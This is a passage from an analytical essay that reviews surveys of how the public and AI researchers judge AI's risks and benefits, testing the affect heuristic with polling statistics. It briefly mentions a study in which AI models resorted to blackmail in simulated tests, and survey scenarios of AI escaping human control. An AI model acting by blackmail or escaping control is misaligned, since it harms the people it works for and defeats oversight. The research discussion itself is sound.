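In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community Driving Safety Concerns*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied the same method to 5,255 Americans whom the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, had surveyed in August 2024. They called the smallest of their four groups, at 10.6% of the public, "AI Ambivalent". The study shows that a group's name is a poor guide to what its members think, so the size of this group is not a reliable measure of how many people still held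 both views.

But the study could not have measured that, because none of its nine questions asked people to rate AI's benefits. Six asked how concerned they were about particular harms, such as impersonation and biased decisions. The other three asked whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation went far enough. The "ambivalent" group was the most excited about AI and trusted it the most. For each of the six harms, 46% to 63% of them were not too concerned or not concerned at all. They are the closest match in any of these surveys to the enthusiasts in Yudkowsky's argument, and they make up about a tenth of the public.

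People who hold both views are easier to find in the largest group, the "Concerned Pragmatists" (43%). "Very concerned" was their most common answer about each of the six harms, yet only 54% of them said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and the rest were at least as excited as concerned.

Rafe and colleagues also found that people who worried more about AI worried more about speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on the road. Some of the differences between people in AI polls may therefore reflect how much they worry in general, or how readily they choose the strongest answer offered, rather than what they think of AI.

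### The same people on both questions

The most direct evidence on how many people expect both benefit and harm from AI comes from Pew Research Center. For its report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 5,023 adults rated the benefits and the risks of AI for society separately in June 2025. The report's chapter *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) gives the results: 57% rated the risks as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high. The other shares in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

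| Rating of AI's effects on society | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Both benefits and risks high | 15% |
| Only risks high | 42% |
| Only benefits high | 10% |
| Neither high | 33% |

Few people saw both high benefits and high risks, as the prediction says. This was mainly because only a quarter of the public saw high benefits. Of that quarter, 60% also saw high risks, compared with 56% of everyone else, so the prospect of benefits did not seem to make people less alert to risk, as Yudkowsky had expected it would.

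The people he warned about, who expect a lot from AI and see no great danger, can't have been more than 10% of the public. The true share may be lower, since some of that 10% could have rated the risk as moderate.

A lower threshold gives a very different result. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up from the same university as the 2020 report. They report separate totals for risk and benefit, so the share of people who expect both can only be calculated as a range.

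| Survey and cut-off | Sees benefit | Sees risk | Sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020, at least "somewhat" | 65% | 76% | at least 41% |
| October 2025, at least "somewhat" | 75% | 86% | at least 61% |
| October 2025, top two answers only | 26% | 49% | anywhere from 0% to 26% |
| Pew, June 2025, "high" | 25% | 57% | 15% (measured) |

Most Americans therefore expect at least some good and some harm from AI, while a small minority expect a great deal of both. Which of these counts as "holding both views" depends on how one reads the prediction. Yudkowsky's example was someone who expected enormous benefits and felt no anxiety. If the prediction is about people like that, the figure of at least 61% counts against it, because few people can see benefits and no risks. Since 86% see some risk, at most about 14% of the public could hold that view.

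The risk and benefit totals both rose by about ten points between the two university surveys. That would be surprising if the public as a whole had simply become more positive or more negative about AI. But the surveys are only loosely comparable. The question was about "democratic society" in 2020 and "society" in 2025. The later survey also began with a much longer description of AI, which mentioned medical research, military programs and machines that can replace humans at many tasks. Reading it could have made people think of both good and bad outcomes.

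Eom and colleagues also asked people what AI would mean for them personally. Only 24% gave one of the top two answers for risk to themselves, about half as many as for risk to society (49%). For benefit, the two figures were almost identical (25.3% and 25.5%). If a general feeling about AI controlled both ratings, asking about the person instead of society would probably have changed the benefit ratings too. People seem able to judge risk and benefit separately when they have a reason to, such as a belief that the worst harms will fall on someone else.

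### What a middle answer means

Other polls put hope and worry on a single scale with a middle option. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In it, 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16% expected it to be positive, 31% expected it to be equally positive and negative, and 13% were unsure.

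The 31% can include people who think AI is a fad that will change very little, as well as people who expect both benefit and harm. It excludes people who expect great benefits and even greater harm, because they will answer "negative".

Offering a middle option also changes the positive and negative totals. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and noted that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. In both Pew's and Gallup's surveys, only 9% gave the positive answer. All five surveys still had more negative than positive answers.

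In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The negative share is 17 points higher than in Pew's February survey, and the positive share is 26 points higher. If the two samples held similar views, more of the people in the middle lean towards "good" than towards "bad" when they have to choose. The polls were eight months apart and asked different questions, so this only hints that people who give mixed answers are not mostly pessimists.

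In the Ipsos poll, 73% said there was a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. That share and the share who said AI was good for society add up to more than 100%, so at least 15% of Americans must have held both views, or more than a third of those who called AI good.

### Worry has not fallen as use has grown

The claim that enthusiasm for AI keeps society's sense of danger low holds only if many people are enthusiastic. In the United States few people are, and their share has fallen. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) with Gottfried and colleagues' figures on ChatGPT use.

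| Year | Has used ChatGPT | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | – | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of people mainly concerned about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as the public first encountered chatbots. It then stayed level while the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled. A 2026 change in the wording of the question about ChatGPT use may account for some of the last increase in use. Even in 2021, when the public knew much less about AI, twice as many people were mainly concerned as were mainly excited.

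A different series, from Bentley University and Gallup, shows more movement. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, attitudes had been improving for two years, but in 2026 nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. It is therefore uncertain whether opinion was flat or improving before 2026, but neither series suggests that growing use has calmed the public.

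People can find AI useful without becoming hopeful about it. In the February 2026 survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it, but only 16% expected AI to be good for society. At least 14% of adults therefore saw a benefit for themselves but did not expect a positive effect on society. If a good experience with a chatbot makes people feel better about AI as a whole, the effect is limited.

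Young Americans are the clearest case of people who use AI heavily but aren't optimistic about it. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% and 28%), but 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. These averages don't show that using AI makes people worry, because the heaviest users among the young may still be the least worried.

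The pattern is different in other countries. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) covers 37 countries. In all 36 where Pew could compare age groups, people under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to have heard or read a lot about AI. In Spain, 67% of the younger group had, compared with 16% of the older group. Typically, the younger group was more likely to be equally concerned and excited, and also more likely to be mainly excited, while the older group was more likely to be mainly concerned.

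This partly fits Yudkowsky's argument that knowing more about a technology should make it easier to see both its benefits and its dangers. But the people who had heard least leaned towards worry, while he had expected people who knew little to lean either way, and his own example was an optimistic one. Age also brings other differences, such as how long a person still has to work in a changing job market. Young adults in Sweden have also become more worried, with the share of under-35s who were more concerned than excited rising from 24% to 45% in a single year.

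### Less worry without more enthusiasm

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has been steady since 2023, but the parties have moved in opposite directions. By 2026, the share had risen from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fallen from 59% to 49% among Republicans.

The Republican trend is useful because it shows worry falling. If enthusiasm had caused the fall, the share who were mainly excited should have grown, but it only rose from 9% to 10%. Nearly all the movement was into the group who were equally concerned and excited, which rose from 31% to 40%. Some of those people may have become more excited without becoming mainly excited, so the affect heuristic could have played a part.

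By October 2026, Republicans and Democrats differed in the way the affect heuristic predicts. In the Ipsos poll, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society, while 63% of Democrats called it bad. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of human extinction (24% vs. 40%) or of greater economic inequality (36% vs. 66%), and more likely than others to think AI would make everyday tasks easier.

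Party loyalty could produce the same differences even if people had no feelings about AI itself. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed slowing its development. Republicans who trust him may therefore believe the danger is small, while Democrats who distrust him may conclude the opposite.

Pew's ratings from June 2025 allow a rough estimate of how much enthusiasm for AI hid its dangers from the public. If the quarter of Americans who rated AI's benefits as high had judged its risks as everyone else did, 56% of the public would have rated the risks as high. The actual figure was 57%, so the estimate gives no support to the idea that the public would be noticeably more alarmed if it were less hopeful. It can't rule out an effect, though, because people who think AI will be powerful may expect both more good and more harm from it, which would offset any tendency to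 overlook the dangers of something they like.

### Lost jobs, lost skills and human extinction

People answered these questions using their own sense of "risk", and most were probably not thinking of the end of humanity. When Pew Research Center asked people to explain their ratings, those with a negative view most often said that AI erodes human abilities and connections. In Pew's 2026 surveys, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure.

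These worries are compatible with a version of Yudkowsky's claim. An enthusiast might agree that AI will put illustrators out of work and make students lazy, and still overlook the chance that it could kill everyone. A poll would record that person as seeing high benefits and high risks. Yudkowsky's chapter was about dangers to much or all of humanity, so the 15% who gave both ratings in 2025 may include some of the people he was criticizing.

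Researchers have done little to close this gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI published between 2011 and early 2025. Almost none of those that collected data covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Most researchers asked about AI in general or about particular uses, such as diagnosis and policing.

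Pollsters began to ask about loss of control more directly in the autumn of 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI altogether. They thought the country had to compete with China, and there was some optimism about medical discoveries. CBS reports these findings separately, so they don't show how many of the worried were also hopeful about medicine.

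People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, according to CBS News. A general dislike of AI could have influenced all of these judgments, or people could have first feared for their livelihoods and then become more negative about AI in general.

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He also mentioned *Terminator*, the film Yudkowsky complained about in 2008, as something people relate to.

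It is hard to tell whether the summer's events increased public worry. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and in February 63% told Pew it was advancing too quickly. But 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while the published AP-NORC answers add up to almost 100% without a "not sure" group. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly", so the later poll is not evidence of a rise.

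The Ipsos poll in October comes closest to the danger that Yudkowsky was writing about.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share calling it a high risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the public is a lot of people to see a high risk of extinction, but "high" is vague. One person might call a 5% chance high because so much is at stake, while another might use the word only for something more likely than not. About as many people (34%) thought there was a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, but The Pulse of NH gives only the separate totals, so the two groups could be almost identical or have no members in common.

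Enthusiasm for AI may partly explain why the remaining two-thirds did not see a high risk of extinction, but it can't fully explain it. Since 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and only 33% called extinction a high risk, at least 24% must have thought AI was bad for society without seeing a high risk of extinction. They may have judged extinction unlikely after some thought, or never have taken the idea seriously. Another possible reason, from Yudkowsky's own list of reasons for complacency, is that nobody alive remembers an extinction.

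## Whether people who see more benefit in AI see less danger

In a German survey, people who saw more benefit in AI saw clearly less risk in it. The link must have been weaker in a later survey of nine countries, where people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to let armies use it. There is much less evidence on how reading about only the benefits or only the risks of AI affects people.

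### Seventy-one things AI might do

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. Each participant rated a random 15 of these scenarios on how likely they were, how risky for the participant personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the six-point ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts.

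The 2024 paper reports a correlation of −0.524 between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 71 scenarios. The researchers first averaged the risk and benefit ratings from the roughly 230 people who saw each scenario, then correlated those averages. AI that improves health, for example, scored +31 for benefit and +5 for risk, while AI that decides about people's deaths scored −43 and +51. The public tended to see the more useful scenarios as less risky, but because the correlation compares scenarios and not individuals, it doesn't show whether the more hopeful people were less worried.

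Answering that question requires averaging each person's ratings over the 15 scenarios they saw, which gives one pair of numbers for each of the 1,100 people. The two papers report both kinds of correlation.

| Correlation between perceived risk and benefit | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Across scenarios | −0.52 | −0.53 |
| Across people | −0.64 | −0.30 |

(The 2025 paper's heading for the correlations across people mentions topics, but its text and margins of error show that the comparison is between people.)

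The correlation across scenarios depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose. Some are harmful or beneficial by definition, such as AI destroying humanity or raising the standard of living, so a list with many of these will produce an inverse relationship between perceived benefit and danger regardless of how people think. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their selection could have produced spurious correlations.

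Among the public, people's average benefit and risk ratings have a strong negative correlation. The best-fitting line accounts for 41% of the variation in average risk ratings. The published averages and test statistics suggest that someone whose average benefit rating was 10 points higher tended to have an average risk rating about 6 points lower.

Even so, most of the hopeful participants saw risk. On average, participants rated risk at +35 and benefit at −5. On the best-fitting line, risk falls to the middle of the scale only when benefit reaches about +52, and few participants can have been that enthusiastic.

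### How strong the link really is

A correlation of −0.64 looks far stronger than the averages Finucane and colleagues found among students, which were −0.12 with unlimited time and −0.37 with limited time.

But the two studies measured different things. Finucane and colleagues correlated ratings of one hazard at a time, and a single rating is noisy because people misread questions or hesitate between two answers. The other study averaged 15 ratings per person, which cancels out most of the noise and leaves the person's general attitude toward AI.

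We can make a rough correction from the published figures. These leanings seem to account for about 28% of the variation in people's ratings of any one scenario, and the leanings on risk and benefit correlate at about −0.75. If nothing else linked the two ratings, their correlation for a single scenario would be about −0.75 × 0.28, or −0.21. It would be stronger if people also liked or disliked particular scenarios. So the German result may be much closer to the students' results than it looks.

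Chance could also have affected the correlation across people, because participants saw different scenarios. Someone who got the scenarios about criminals and warfare would give high risk ratings and low benefit ratings on average, whatever they thought of AI. But these differences in scenarios probably account for only about 2% of the variation in people's average risk ratings, so they can't explain the result.

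It is harder to rule out that people's answering habits affected the results. The 2024 paper describes the benefit scale as running from useful to useless, but the 2025 paper gives the reverse order. If the first description is right, people who tended to click on the same side of every scale would have made the inverse relationship look stronger than it was. The researchers did remove 254 of the original 1,354 participants for rushing, failing an attention check or not finishing.

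Half of the remaining respondents finished within 9.8 minutes, in which they gave 75 ratings and answered questions about their background and personality. They therefore spent less than eight seconds on each rating, on average. Brauner and colleagues accept that the survey captured emotional reactions more than careful weighing, so it may show people's first impressions of AI better than their considered judgments.

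### Scenarios that are both risky and useful

Despite the inverse relationship, the public saw many scenarios as both risky and useful. The table sorts the 71 scenarios by whether their published average ratings fell above or below the middle of each scale.

| Average rating | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky and useful | 29 | 29 |
| Risky and not useful | 39 | 22 |
| Safe and useful | 1 | 16 |
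| Safe and not useful | 2 | 2 |
| Exactly in the middle on one scale | 0 | 2 |

The correlation across scenarios was almost the same in both groups, but the experts considered 16 scenarios safe and useful and the public only one, AI as a conversation partner in elderly care.

For example, the public thought self-driving cars were the most likely scenario and rated them both useful (+22) and risky (+36). The experts rated them more useful (+55) and slightly safe (−11). This fits the affect heuristic, which predicts that people who see more benefit will see less risk. But someone who knows how well the cars drive could also have good reason to give both of the experts' ratings.

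The survey contains little about the dangers that concerned Yudkowsky. Only three of its 71 scenarios clearly describe a catastrophe or something that could lead to one: AI destroys humanity, escapes human control or considers humans a threat. Each participant saw 15 scenarios, so a typical participant would have seen at most one of these three. The correlation across people therefore mostly reflects views on matters such as hiring, surveillance and medicine.

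The answers about catastrophe are also difficult to interpret. The experts gave AI that destroys humanity a risk rating of +31, well below the +70 they gave to AI that writes news independently. They probably rated extinction low because they did not expect it to happen (they put its likelihood at −76), not because they thought it would do less harm than news articles. The public thought extinction more likely than the experts did (−20) and rated its risk at +42, still below the +58 they gave to AI that decides whom to hire and fire.

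### One verdict or two judgments

The survey can also be used to check Finucane and colleagues' model, in which one overall feeling directs judgments of both risk and benefit. If they are right, the two judgments should be unrelated among people with the same overall feeling.

The closest thing to a measure of feeling in the survey is the rating from negative to positive, which the researchers call value. Among the public, value had a correlation of −0.749 with risk and +0.869 with benefit. A standard formula then gives the correlation between risk and benefit that would remain among people who gave AI the same value:

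(−0.639 − (−0.749 × 0.869)) / √((1 − 0.749²) × (1 − 0.869²)) = 0.04.

For the experts, the same calculation gives 0.00. In both groups, the inverse relationship disappears once overall value is held constant, as the model predicts.

This doesn't prove that the feeling came first. Participants rated value last, so they may have based that rating on the risks and benefits they had just rated. If they did, comparing people who gave the same value rating would itself create a positive correlation between risk and benefit, because someone who sees more benefit than another person but gives the same value rating must usually see more risk too. That correlation could have hidden a direct link between the two judgments, but the two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly in both groups, which would be quite a coincidence.

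Risk also made less difference to the experts' ratings of AI's overall value than to the public's. Among members of the public who gave the same benefit rating, those who rated risk 10 points higher rated AI's value 3.6 points lower. Among the experts, the difference was 2.0 points. Benefit mattered more than risk in both groups, about twice as much for the public and three times as much for the experts.

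Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may reduce the influence of risk on experts' judgments. But the difference between experts and the public appears only when comparing people with one another. When the researchers compared scenarios instead, risk reduced value by almost the same amount in both groups (4.8 points for experts and 5.0 for the public). Experts seem to have disliked the riskier scenarios about as much as the public did, but experts who saw more risk in AI overall were not much more negative about it.

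An expert who rates the risk as high and still approves of AI has noticed the danger and decided to accept it, unlike the enthusiast Yudkowsky worried about.

### Whether knowledge weakens the link

If people rely on feeling when they lack information, perceived risk and benefit should be less closely linked among people who know more about AI. The results fit this prediction. The correlation across people was −0.30 for the experts and −0.64 for the public, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

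Time is unlikely to be the reason, since the experts also answered quickly, with a median of 9.5 minutes. But the two groups differed in more than knowledge. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 experts were men. They answered in English and the public in German. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and by emailing people who had published on AI or spoken at conferences. Many were not very senior, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of the field.

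The experts may also have been more alike in their attitudes. If nearly everyone in a group likes AI, differences in liking can't produce much of a correlation, even if all of them judge entirely by feeling. The weaker correlation among experts is therefore some evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about information, but not strong evidence.

A better test would compare well-informed and poorly informed members of the public. Brauner and colleagues measured what they call AI readiness, using a questionnaire originally designed for medical students. People who scored higher saw less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.175) and more benefit (+0.274).

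These figures show that readiness goes with a more favourable view of AI, but they don't show that it weakens the link between risk and benefit. A trait that lowers one rating and raises the other adds to the inverse relationship, though here only slightly. If readiness were the only thing connecting the two ratings, their correlation would be about −0.05 (−0.175 × 0.274). The questionnaire also relies on people's own descriptions of how well they understand AI, and enthusiasts may overestimate their understanding.

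Other research is mixed on whether knowing more about a technology makes people more or less worried about it. In their review of earlier studies, Brauner and colleagues cite one in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another in which knowledge of self-driving cars increased trust and so reduced perceived risk. Neither result is about the link between perceived benefit and perceived risk.

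Brauner and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could make the necessary comparison by grouping the 1,100 participants according to AI readiness and calculating the correlation for each group. Comparing frequent and occasional users of AI in the same way would show whether experience weakens the link.

### Nine countries and military AI

In a survey for *Beyond Killer Robots* that began in January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries about AI's effects on society. The questions are closer to Yudkowsky's subject than most of the German scenarios are. One of the four statements about risk was that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity, and another was that people risk losing control over their lives as AI makes more decisions. One of the statements about benefits was that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats.

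The researchers studied what makes people support military uses of AI. Participants rated six such uses, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. As expected, each extra point of perceived benefit from AI on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, after allowing for perceived risk, attitudes to military force and several other factors.

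The researchers had predicted that perceived risk would reduce support. Instead, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support. The same was true of the system that kills without human intervention, which was the least popular use in every country.

A simple version of the affect heuristic does not easily explain this. If each person's view of AI were a single feeling, people who saw more risk in AI would tend to like it less, and so should be less willing to give it weapons.

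The researchers suggest two explanations. People who find AI dangerous may want their own country to have it before an enemy does. Or a high risk rating may partly reflect a belief that AI is important, and a person who believes that could easily expect great benefits too. A third possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make perceived risk and support rise together.

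The survey's results limit how strongly perceived risk and perceived benefit could have been correlated. The researchers reported a variance inflation factor of 1.18 for perceived risk, which means that the other factors in their analysis together accounted for 1 − 1/1.18, or about 15%, of its variation. Perceived benefit was one of those factors, so its correlation with perceived risk can't have been stronger than the square root of 0.15, which puts it between −0.39 and +0.39.

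Even the most negative of these values is weaker than the German survey's −0.64. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. Participants said how far they agreed with each statement, so people who tend to agree with statements in general would score high for both risk and benefit. Some pairs of benefit and risk statements also depended on the same belief about what AI can do. For example, anyone who thinks AI is persuasive has a reason to agree both with the benefit that it helps political parties communicate with voters and with the risk that it will help them manipulate voters.

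Differences between countries may have had the opposite effect. On average, people in China saw more benefit and less risk in AI than people in Britain, France or Germany.

| Average on a scale from 1 to 7 | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 |
| Britain | 4.37 | 5.39 |
| France | 4.25 | 5.43 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 4.91 |

Combining countries like these lowers the overall correlation, even if hopeful and doubtful people within each country are equally worried. National differences could come from government policy, news coverage or how people in each country use rating scales, so they are weak evidence about how individuals judge AI. In all four countries, both averages were above 4, the middle of the scale.

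General anxiety could also lead people to see more danger in AI without thinking it any less useful. Brauner and colleagues describe research in China and Germany that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and other negative emotions.

### What happens after people read warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that partly tests how one-sided information about AI affects judgments of its risks and benefits. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes what readers believe about it, and they found little sign that it does. They also gave a separate group of Americans a set of severe warnings, to check that reading could change people's views at all.

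The 97 people in this group read extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a study in which AI models resorted to blackmail in simulated tests. They answered questions about AI before and after reading.

Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change than no change. After the warnings, people saw AI's effect on society as less positive (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and were less confident that testing could make AI safe (about 37).

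These results don't show whether the warnings made AI seem less beneficial. The question about society used a single scale from "mostly positive" to "mostly negative", so it measured only the balance of benefit and harm. Someone who expected as many medical advances as before, but now also feared a catastrophe, would give a more negative answer even without the affect heuristic.

The questions about work come closest to a separate measure of benefit. Participants said whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether they would prefer it in those jobs, and whether it would replace human experts and human interaction. If dislike makes a technology seem less useful, the warnings might have lowered these ratings. But the evidence from the combined score favoured no change over a change by a factor of about seven.

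This is only weak evidence against the affect heuristic. The warnings described AI as powerful, which could have made it seem more capable while dislike made it seem less attractive. And a person who thinks AI will match human doctors may see that as a threat to jobs rather than a benefit.

The evidence was inconclusive on whether the warnings made people more afraid of losing control of AI, one of the dangers they had just read about. The questions about control were different before and after the reading, which would have made a real shift in those beliefs harder to detect, while the question about society was the same both times. People's general verdict on AI may therefore only appear to have changed more readily than their beliefs about this specific danger, a pattern one might expect if they were responding to a feeling.

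Even with separate ratings, this group's answers could have shown only whether bad news about AI makes it seem less useful. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, that effect was larger than the one that worried Yudkowsky, in which good news about a technology's benefits makes it seem safer. Hou and colleagues had no group that read only about AI's benefits.

Testing his claim would require such a group to rate risk and benefit separately. Researchers could also hurry half of the participants and measure everyone's knowledge of AI beforehand, to see whether good news has more influence on people who are short of time or information.

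## AI researchers and company leaders on benefit and danger

AI researchers and the heads of AI companies know more about AI than most people, and many of them hope for a great deal from it, so they are a good group for checking whether enthusiasm hides danger. Most researchers in a large 2023 survey expected advanced AI to do more good than harm, but nearly half of these optimists also saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction. Several company leaders also express both views, while some well-known enthusiasts see hardly any danger.

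### The first surveys of experts

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive and how it would affect humanity. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. The experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. This estimate is for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the most hopeful experts worried less than the others.

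The longest series of such surveys began in 2016 with 352 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round's median estimates as a 20% chance of an extremely good long-run outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

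A separate team surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and found a little less worry. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Eleven percent were certain that the outcome would be good, giving no probability to harm or to AI making little difference.

The 11% of researchers who were certain of a good outcome are the closest match in any of the expert surveys to the young Yudkowsky, who expected more from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. The paper suggests that they may have been overconfident, which seems right, since it is hard to see how anyone could be sure. The other 89% gave some probability to an outcome that was not good.

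### Optimists who see a chance of extinction

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

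In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these "net optimists", 48.4% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

| Group in 2023 | Share of respondents | Gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Net optimists | 68% | 48% |
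| Everyone else | 32% | 78% |
| All respondents | 100% | 58% |

About a third of all respondents were therefore optimists who saw at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the claim that few people hold both views, at least among researchers and at that threshold.

The table also shows an inverse relationship, with the optimists much less likely than the others to see a serious chance of catastrophe. When both are coded as yes or no, the correlation between them is about −0.28. This is weak evidence of a psychological link, because the five probabilities had to add up to 100%, so a respondent who gave more to the bad outcomes had less left for the good ones. If researchers had divided their 100 points at random, without favouring any outcome, the points for any two outcomes would still have a correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

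The survey can show how many researchers hold both views, but it is nearly useless for testing whether seeing more benefit makes a person see less risk.

The optimists are also a broader group than the people Yudkowsky had in mind. Someone who thinks AI will probably be mildly useful counts as a net optimist, as does someone who expects it to cure every disease. Grace and colleagues don't say how much danger the strongest optimists saw, but they write that many respondents who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

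Grace and colleagues also asked directly about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A 5% answer could be a considered estimate or a polite way of saying that one can't rule something out. When they asked a different group about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. Losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the second chance can't be larger than the first, but naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

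Researchers who see a real danger can still think other people's fears are poorly founded. In the same survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstanding AI research. The question did not specify which concerns.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures from the 1,580 researchers in the analysis. The table compares them with the figures from the two previous rounds.

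| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across three wordings of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

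Portfolio does not divide these answers between optimists and pessimists, so they can't show whether the 2023 overlap persisted a year later. They show that researchers who saw a large danger disagreed about what to do. When asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. At least some of the researchers who gave a 10% chance of extinction must therefore have preferred the current speed or a faster one.

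### Experts and the American public

Portfolio reports a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The gap is very large, but the question measured only the balance of good and harm. The experts may like AI more, know more about it, or have more to gain from it. The German survey by Brauner and colleagues is better evidence that experts see both less risk and more benefit, because it used separate ratings for each.

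The public also seems to expect less of AI than experts do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other forecasters. According to Portfolio, members of the public expected less progress than these experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public.

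The public expects less progress in AI than experts do but takes a gloomier view of the result. If the two groups differed only in how powerful they thought AI would be, the public would expect less harm. They must also disagree about something else, such as whether companies will control AI or who will get the benefits.

### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He asked 111 people with graduate training, work experience or publications in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements. He defined AGI as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

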